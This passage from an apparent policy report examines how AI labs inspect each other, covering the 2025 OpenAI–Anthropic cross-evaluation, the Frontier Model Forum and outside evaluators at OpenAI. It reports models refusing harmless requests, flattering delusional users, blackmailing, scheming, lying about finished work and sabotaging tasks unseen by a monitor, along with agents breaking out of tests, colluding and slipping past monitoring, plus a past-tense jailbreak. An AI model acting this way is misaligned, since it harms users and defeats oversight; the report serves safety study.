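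The European Union also separates what regulators see from what the public sees. Companies may sign its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The office's copy is generally unredacted. The public gets a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and the company may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published.

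A rival normally gets only the public version under either system. Regulators could give a peer inspection team more than that, but not everything, such as the full results of a safety test without the training method. Under California law, giving an outsider a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a lab could already let a rival test an unreleased model without first publishing a report.

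Courts may not accept every claim that disclosure would destroy trade secrets. xAI has challenged a separate Californian law that requires developers to disclose some information about their training data. Appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*).

### How long an AI secret stays valuable

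If rivals would soon discover a secret anyway, an AI lab would lose little by showing it to them a year later. The evidence suggests that many technical secrets lose much of their value within about a year.

OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's size, but competitors took only about a year to match its performance. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the model's full reasoning partly for competitive reasons. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests, and published the main method used to train it. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek might have taken longer to catch up on its own.

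The research group Epoch AI estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a secret method that halves the computing power needed is worth about eight months of ordinary progress. One that cuts it by a fifth is worth less than three months, and one that cuts it by three-quarters is worth about 16. These are rough averages, and a lab with several secret methods could stay ahead for longer.

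Companies' own behaviour suggests similar periods. In 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying publication of some important papers on generative AI by six months. It has also reportedly barred some British employees from joining competitors for up to a year, about as long as the restrictions on clean teams in mergers last.

Some secrets stay sensitive longer than others. A release date is worthless to a competitor once the model is out, but a description of a lab's defences could help a thief for years if the lab doesn't change them. An old model's weights may still be dangerous to release even if they have little commercial value.

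Labs could therefore show inspectors the evidence immediately and let rivals read most of it a year later, so that rivals could check whether the inspectors had been too lenient. California already requires developers to keep unredacted originals for five years, so legislators could add a deadline for companies to publish anything that is no longer sensitive.

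## What OpenAI and Anthropic found when they tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, a method that exposes fewer trade secrets than most other kinds of inspection. Both published their results on 27 August. They wanted to understand problems that their own tests may have missed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*.

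Both companies have long since replaced the tested models, so the results are now more useful as evidence of what rivals can learn by testing each other's models than as a guide to current products.

### Public models with some filters off

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests Anthropic ran in June and early July. They covered four OpenAI models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were general-purpose, and o3 and o4-mini, which reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI's report (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

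Each company tested the other's models through the public application programming interface (API), which software developers use to send a model questions and receive its answers. Each relaxed some of its API's safety filters for the other, because they would have interfered with some of the tests. An ordinary customer, still subject to those filters, could not have run all the same tests. The results describe how the models themselves behaved, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, where further filters might have stopped a harmful answer.

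The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the risk that either had misunderstood how to use the other's models. The exchange also gave each a chance to ask for kinder wording, though there is no public evidence that either did.

The two companies did not have equal access to each other's models. OpenAI's report quotes the reasoning Claude wrote before answering, but Anthropic could not run any test that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

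### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic's automated auditor was a version of Claude without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The auditor worked from 250 short instructions, playing a user and inventing situations for the model under test, such as a job at a financial firm or control of a city's water supply. Another Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages and another 250 of 80 messages.

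GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their standing instructions encouraged them to comply, they often helped with plainly harmful requests. The tested models gave advice on planning terrorist attacks, making bombs and buying nuclear materials, and in most cases the auditor only had to ask. In a milder example, GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee investments for a 68-year-old retired widow who had said she worried about volatility. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but usually needed a more elaborate pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious.

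Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models overall. But o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, which it did in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The worst cases involved simulated users who seemed delusional. The models usually began by suggesting the user seek help, but became encouraging after a few messages. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient who thought her doctor was poisoning her as part of a growing conspiracy.

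Anthropic also placed the models in fictional situations that gave them a reason and an opportunity to blackmail someone. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so the figures can't be compared with those for Claude. Bowman and colleagues treat the results as proof that the behaviour is possible, not as a measure of how often it would occur.

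### OpenAI's tests of Claude

Claude did best on instruction hierarchy, the order of priority a model should give to conflicting instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test in which the user tried to extract a password that the developer had given the model to keep secret. In longer conversations where users pushed a model to break the developer's rules, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and beat the other models by more.

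They still made some odd mistakes. In one example, Opus 4 recognised that the user was trying to trick it and explained that it would not respond, but quoted the password in its explanation.

Claude scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden answers. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. After reading Claude's apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. Claude was most vulnerable to questions rephrased in the past tense. For example, it might refuse to give the most effective tactics for promoting racism, but it gave a list when asked which tactics had been most effective in the past.

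The companies' models differed most on hallucination, or stating falsehoods as facts. OpenAI asked factual questions with web browsing switched off, and the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of them. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones.

Claude's answers were not always reliable even when it refused many questions. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 refused 81 per cent of the time and was right in only a quarter of the answers it gave. Opus 4 refused 62 per cent of the time and was right in half of its answers.

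OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions or lies about what it has done. It had designed 13 situations with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and ran each one 100 times per model. In one, the model had to complete an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did poorly.

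These averages can hide large differences between situations. A model that schemed in 65 per cent of runs of one situation and never in the other 12 would average 5 per cent, the same as a model that schemed in 5 per cent of runs of every situation. OpenAI therefore also counted the situations that produced no scheming.

### Tests built around the tester's own models

Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. OpenAI's staff had found many of the prompts in its instruction tests by attacking its own models, and then replayed them word for word to Claude. Those prompts may have missed other weaknesses in Claude. OpenAI had also developed most of the scheming situations against its smaller reasoning models, although the two companies' models had almost the same results.

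Anthropic had the same problem in reverse, because it had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Its software also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. In most tests, they had to type commands as ordinary text, in a format Anthropic had optimised for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's own system for operating tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations.

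In a separate test of sabotage, models had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without another model detecting the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded much more often. Anthropic thought most of the difference arose because its software did not preserve hidden reasoning from one step to the next, so the result may not mean that the Claude models are more dangerous.

A good score on a rival's test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The tester may have looked only for the faults its own models have, or used the other company's models so clumsily that they could not do much harm.

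### What the companies learned

Neither company named a serious, previously unknown fault in its own models when describing what it learned. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities and that it had already seen how well its reasoning models did. It valued the tests on subjects it had studied less, such as whistleblowing and the strange spiritual language that models sometimes use in very long conversations. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, but did not name a specific one.

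The companies arguably learned more about their tests. OpenAI's grader made mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude, partly because it misclassified refusals that came with an offer of legitimate help. For instance, when a landlord wanted to discriminate, Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully, and the grader marked this as a failure. A company that tested only its own models might not notice how much its grader's accuracy depended on how those models refuse.

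OpenAI also noticed that o3's reasoning usually stated its plans to lie explicitly, while Opus 4's tended to avoid words associated with deception even as the model deceived. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for such words could work well at OpenAI but miss the same behaviour at Anthropic. This finding is useful to both companies, and neither could have made it by testing only its own models.

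Both companies expected other methods to contribute more to testing in future. Anthropic thought joint exercises would be a small part of its testing because they take so much organising. It thought publishing its test materials would reach more people. OpenAI wanted more standardised testing software and saw a particular role for independent bodies such as the British and American institutes.

### What the testers could not see

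The exercise covered only released models. Anthropic could find out that GPT-4.1 would help a user plan an attack, but not whether OpenAI had known this before releasing it or who had decided the risk was acceptable. Neither company examined how the other trained its models, used them internally or protected their weights. The outside firms that OpenAI admitted in November 2026, by contrast, can see checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

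The results also came too late to affect any release decision. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, after the tests but before the reports, so Anthropic's findings on ChatGPT's main models were out of date when the public read them.

### Access that a rival can withdraw

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, an August 2025 article by TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

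Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers who took part, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. But a tester that depends on the company it is testing for access has a reason to soften its criticism.

Terms like Anthropic's are a more immediate obstacle to testing a rival's public model than antitrust law is. An exception for safety testing helps, but it is hard to say where safety testing stops. For instance, OpenAI could have improved its own models using what it learned about how well Claude follows instructions.

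Testing also creates a risk of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, points out that anyone who can question a model can collect the answers needed for this. Anthropic's auditor alone produced thousands of conversations. A contract could let named staff run agreed tests and forbid them to train anything on the answers, though it would be hard to enforce.

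OpenAI has since had a similar dispute, this time as the supplier. In August 2026 it announced plans to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It reversed the decision in December after agreeing stronger protections for its models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Both companies had money at stake in that deal. A safety test brings in no revenue, so a lab has less reason to spend months negotiating one.

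### No second round

As of early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published another cross-evaluation, nor does any group that includes Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. No such tests have emerged from the joint safety work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were doing in September.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing on a second round of testing. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported negotiations over a new agreement. According to the terms relayed in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the agreement would have been legally binding, given each company API access to the other's commercial models, and prevented either from keeping the other's data.

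Sources disagree about what happened to the deal. Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes the talks as continuing. Ehsan, relying on a summary by The AI Daily Brief, writes that the companies got as far as drafting contracts and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's account better fits The Information's headline and its introduction, which refers back to a time before the summer's cybersecurity incidents.

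Even if the companies had signed the deal, it would again have covered only models already on sale. The ban on keeping data would have made distillation harder, but it might also have forced testers to delete the conversations behind their findings. In 2025, OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes by going back and reading such conversations.

On 14 September, Elon Musk proposed a more ambitious arrangement in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let competitors test their models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos de sus competidores*. He argued that companies currently evaluate their own models, and that rivals would be far more likely to find problems. He said the other companies had not accepted the idea.

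If eight or nine companies each tested all the others, every round would require 56 or 72 evaluations. Airlines began sharing audits to avoid this kind of duplication. Testing before release would also raise the antitrust risk.

Ehsan reports that Musk also said that if a company released a model after a rival had warned that it was dangerous, "the liability in that case would be enormous." That liability is the scheme's main attraction, because it would give warnings some force. Ehsan thinks it also makes a voluntary scheme unstable, since a company that stays out avoids creating written evidence against itself. A rival would also have a reason to exaggerate, because a well-timed warning could delay a competing product. Someone independent would have to judge whether the warning was justified.

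### Candour or marketing

The 2025 reports contain some evidence of candour. Anthropic wrote that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude was better at following the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI also checked a result that made Claude look worse than OpenAI's models and told readers that the gap was mostly due to an error.

Both reports also served their publishers' commercial interests. OpenAI repeatedly pointed out that GPT-5, then less than a month old, had improved on the models Anthropic tested. It said Claude's frequent refusals limited the model's usefulness, although OpenAI's own reasoning models gave more false answers. VentureBeat presented the exercise partly as a way for businesses to choose between models.

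Reciprocal reviews could also lead to mutual praise. OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed each other, which the American accounting profession did not allow two audit firms to do. Anthropic concluded that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". That may well have been true, but each company had a reason to be lenient while the other was reviewing its models.

The companies now have more reason to attack each other. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements in February 2026 mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and that Altman called them "clearly dishonest". By June, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, both companies were preparing to go public, and executives at each had pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans. An embarrassing test result could now drive away investors as well as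 customers.

An outsider that runs the same tests on every developer's models has less of this conflict. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the start-up Gray Swan now publishes such comparisons. If rivals test each other again, they could agree in advance to publish every result, so that neither can select the most damaging ones. They could also delay publishing dangerous flaws. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a weakness before they reveal it, and a similar deadline would give a lab time to repair its model without letting it keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

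## What AI developers already tell one another through the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI and Anthropic have published only one round of tests on each other's models, but they and four other companies have a permanent channel for exchanging safety information, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023.

Amazon and Meta joined later. In June 2026 the FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six companies as members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The list did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek.

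Their absence probably isn't due to weak models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and to publicly acknowledge the risks they pose. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a developer some months behind the leaders can still qualify.

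Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) pay for it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board, according to its *Our mission*. This would be a poor arrangement for an inspectorate, because members could withdraw its funding, as American accountants did to their own oversight board. In 2024 the FMF expected a global advisory board from across the AI field to inform its work, but its website no longer mentions one. The FMF has a policy against lobbying, so it is more independent of its members' political interests than the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety, which sits inside a lobbying group.

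### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement on sharing information. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what it should cover and how to protect the companies legally. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information.

The first category is vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which is the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data. The second is threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into a developer's systems and reach its models. The third is capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including helping to make biological weapons, carrying out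 cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

Only members may receive this information, and they may use it only for the nine safety or security purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 briefing, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Suppose Google found a phrase that made several companies' models ignore their safeguards. Meta could add the phrase to its own tests, block it, or generate training examples that teach its model to resist it. But Meta could not use what Google sent to make its model better at writing software, or to advertise that Google's model was easy to fool.

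These limits are a sensible way to handle the overlap between safety and capability, because they restrict what a rival may do with information instead of trying to sort all knowledge into safe and sensitive kinds. But they depend on members being honest. If Meta trained a better product on information from Google, Google would have the same trouble proving it that owners of other AI trade secrets have.

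The FMF has described the agreement in several summaries but does not appear to have published the text. The summaries don't cover how quickly a member should pass on a warning, who decides whether information falls into one of the categories, or what happens to a member that misuses what it receives. Since sharing is voluntary, a company could presumably sign, receive everyone else's warnings and send none of its own.

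### What members have shared

The first exchanges, before the agreement, were modest. The FMF tried out briefings on work its members were publishing, including several jailbreaks Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies about this work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, questions that could come from a legitimate scientist or someone planning an attack. Companies have good reason to share this work, since a model that refused every question about viruses would be useless to a vaccine researcher, while answering them all would be dangerous.

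In its May briefing, the FMF also says that shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it does not describe any of them. It has not reported how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them or how long they took to arrive. The airlines' data-sharing programme made larger claims and had much better figures, yet federal auditors could trace few of its safety measures to the confidential data. Nobody outside the FMF has published a similar check on its record, and nearly everything known about the scheme comes from the FMF itself.

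The FMF's examples are also mostly about jailbreaks. Outsiders often find these weaknesses for themselves, and a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a company gives up little by sharing them. Telling rivals that an unreleased model had learned to do something dangerous would be more impressive. The agreement allows such disclosures under "capabilities of concern", and the FMF reports that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, but it gives no example of a disclosure like this.

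### Joining forces against copying

The best-known use of the FMF is against Chinese competitors. In April 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to detect adversarial distillation (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026)). Adversarial distillation means distilling a rival's model in breach of its terms of service.

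Pooling information should help labs detect this kind of copying. Suppose someone copying their models needs three million answers and collects a million from each of three labs, through hundreds of accounts. Each lab might see only some busy customers. If OpenAI identified the accounts and shared their network addresses or payment details, Anthropic and Google could search for the same customers on their own systems.

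Meserole told Congress that distillation is a security problem as well as a commercial one. The copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier releases it openly, criminals can use it without anyone monitoring them. He may well be right, but the three labs would want to stop the copying even if it were safe, because they are losing the value of research they paid for.

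The episode shows that competitors can set up and use a channel for sharing information when they have a common enemy, but it is weak evidence that they would submit to inspection. A lab that reports someone for copying its models exposes only another party's misconduct, as a bank does when it warns other banks about an attacker. If the lab reports that its own agents broke out of a test, however, it gives rivals evidence to use against it with customers, investors and legislators.

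### The summer of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 were a much harder test of the FMF, because the four companies that reported them are all members. The agreement seems broad enough to cover a warning about agents escaping from tests, since its third category includes autonomous behaviour by models. The May briefing also recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other early signs of trouble. But the FMF's accounts of its sharing in February, May and June all predate the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so they can't show whether any member used the FMF to warn the others, or when.

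There is a little evidence of contact by other routes. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) indicates that the joint work OpenAI described in mid-September probably began around August, after the break-in. It doesn't establish that anyone sent a warning in July, when it would have been most useful.

Public disclosure was sometimes slow. Australia's prime minister revealed on 23 September that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics website, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). If OpenAI knew before the announcement, it could have warned its rivals privately.

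Another incident shows why a lab might hesitate. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Other developers would want to know what went wrong so they could check their own switches, but most companies would dislike explaining such a failure to them.

No lab could tell its rivals about every security incident. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of them involving agents, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites. Meserole had argued in June that channels like the FMF should focus on meaningful, actionable information so that important warnings don't get lost. That is good advice, but it lets the company whose agents misbehaved decide what is important. An inspector could draw a random sample of the incidents the company doesn't share.

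### Why the FMF does not inspect anyone

The FMF's three mandates are to identify good safety practices, advance research and help information flow. The FMF has put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations. None of its mandates involves checking whether a member does what it claims, which makes it very different from INPO.

| | INPO | FMF |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Inspects each plant about every two years | No inspections |
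| Ratings | Grades each plant and shows the grades to chief executives | No grades |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, appeals to the board and dearer insurance | None in its published accounts of the agreement |
| Expulsion | Can suspend a member, though it had never done so by 2007 | No expulsion rule in those accounts |
| Staff | Permanent inspectors and people on loan from operators | An executive director, with members' experts contributing to the work |
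| Regulator | Tells the NRC about serious problems at a plant | Takes no part in mandatory incident reporting |

In the May briefing, the FMF defends its narrow role by arguing that information sharing depends on trust, and that companies will quickly stop contributing if they fear that what they reveal will lead to a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. Keeping to a few well-defined risks also lets the FMF bring together the technical teams who work on them, and saves everyone from receiving many reports they can't use.

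For the same reason, the FMF wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from any reporting the law requires. If describing a near miss to other members triggered a duty to report it to the government, a company's lawyers would tell its engineers to describe fewer near misses. The FMF's slides for a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that the FMF is not involved in mandatory reporting.

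The briefing also warns against reporting deadlines that leave no time to find the cause of an incident, since early reports may be wrong. That is a fair objection to deadlines for formal reports to a regulator, but a poor reason to delay warning another lab, which could check its test environments after a one-sentence message and get the explanation later.

INPO's and the airlines' reasons for keeping reports confidential support the FMF's main argument. An Anthropic engineer who now sends OpenAI a jailbreak through the FMF might hesitate if the FMF also graded Anthropic's defences. This is a reason to have a different body do the inspecting, but it doesn't show that inspection is unnecessary. Both INPO and the airlines also have a public regulator.

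Speaking about channels for sharing information, Meserole told Congress that building on existing relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". His own organisation runs one such channel. By September, three of the organisation's founders were planning a new institution.

### The plan for a standards authority

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set industry standards. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

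Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The group is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It does not appear to have launched by early December.

The companies had wanted the federal government to oversee the planned standards authority. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a fuller account in Chinese, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three labs to find a consensus within the industry first.

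SAFA would come closer to inspection than the FMF does. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, and decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs. It would also define how the labs' voluntary safety promises should work in practice, which might make it easier to tell when a lab had broken one.

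The planners disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some think CAISI, the government's centre, has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and want SAFA to do additional tests. If SAFA only approves auditors, it will resemble the Center for Offshore Safety, which accredits the firms that audit oil companies. To run tests, it will need its own technical staff and access to unreleased models. As reported, neither version would have one lab's employees inspect another lab.

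The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most firms that sell shares to the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business, and the SEC supervises its work. No law would require labs to belong to SAFA, so a lab that disliked an audit could perhaps leave. SAFA would also have no public supervisor, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers have yet to be set out.

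SAFA's coverage is also uncertain. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the thresholds, and some people fear that this would let its three founders write rules that keep competitors out. A start-up that had to pay for an approved auditor might reasonably share that fear.

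One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern. The FMF's record gives this view some support. After three years, its members had a confidential channel, a research fund and a collection of guidance, but no way to check one another's test environments before agents started escaping from them.

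## What outside evaluators inside the labs may see and publish

Since July 2026, outsiders from small research organisations have been working inside OpenAI on the kind of checking that the Frontier Model Forum does not do. These organisations don't sell chatbots, so OpenAI has less to fear from them than from a competitor's engineers. Their terms therefore give a rough upper limit on the access a rival's inspectors could expect. If OpenAI won't let a neutral researcher read its staff's internal messages, it is very unlikely to let someone from Anthropic read them.

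OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, though the testers have mostly worked from outside the company. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. Outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the versions OpenAI was considering for launch.

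METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through the API in June. OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. An evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish is not very independent, though METR disclosed this condition to its readers.

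### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR published the results in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

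If the three people had spent eight hours a day for six days just reading, at one item a minute, they would have got through about an eighth of what the agents wrote. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged that such agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later complained that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

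The investigators were mainly short of time and people, which looser secrecy rules would not have fixed. An INPO-style team of 18 working for ten days would have had 1,440 hours, enough to read every item once but do nothing else. Large swarms of agents may soon produce more than any human team can read. Inspectors will then depend on AI tools, which will also need inspection.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

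METR and Redwood also ran a separate pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, each sending one researcher to test the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, describes the researchers' access, which included internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff. Under rules similar to those for a clean team in a merger, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

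The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents act undetected by the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes when they announced the findings on 22 October.

This is the best evidence so far that close access helps evaluators find faults. In three weeks, two people found faults that OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed, and they could hardly have found them by questioning a public chatbot. The secrecy rules did not prevent this because OpenAI let the researchers read its code while controlling where they could take it.

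OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently tell readers that it had done so. They said they expected more openness in future. The ten-week delay between the end of the pilot and the announcement is easier to defend, because it gave OpenAI time to fix the faults before they became public. But without a follow-up visit like those INPO makes to check a plant's corrections, the public must rely on OpenAI's own account of whether the fixes worked.

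### What evaluators asked for and what companies promised

Amodei's and Altman's September pledges left most terms open. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to settle some of them in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR and Transluce. Those two organisations would do this kind of evaluation, so the letter is partly one side's opening position in a negotiation.

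The signatories set five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and should have no owner, governor or significant other customer among the frontier developers. No payment may depend on their findings.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak to the board without a filter. Developers may redact reports only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security and intellectual property.
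- Developers should not punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their money.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The last condition is roughly what Altman had promised when he spoke of "employee-like access".

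Developers then made a more formal but weaker commitment. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

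An external auditor could do much less than an embedded evaluator. It might confirm that a company has a procedure for stopping a runaway agent, and that the right people have signed it, without checking whether any agent had run away. Deloitte's favourable review of Arthur Andersen shows how little assurance a sound procedure can give. The accord does apply to Meta, though the open letter welcomes statements only from Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and not from Meta's leader.

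ITPro reported that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its evaluators in November. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating to the easier of its two promises, though he hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. All four focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards for when they don't.

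| Evaluator | Team and timing | Question | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
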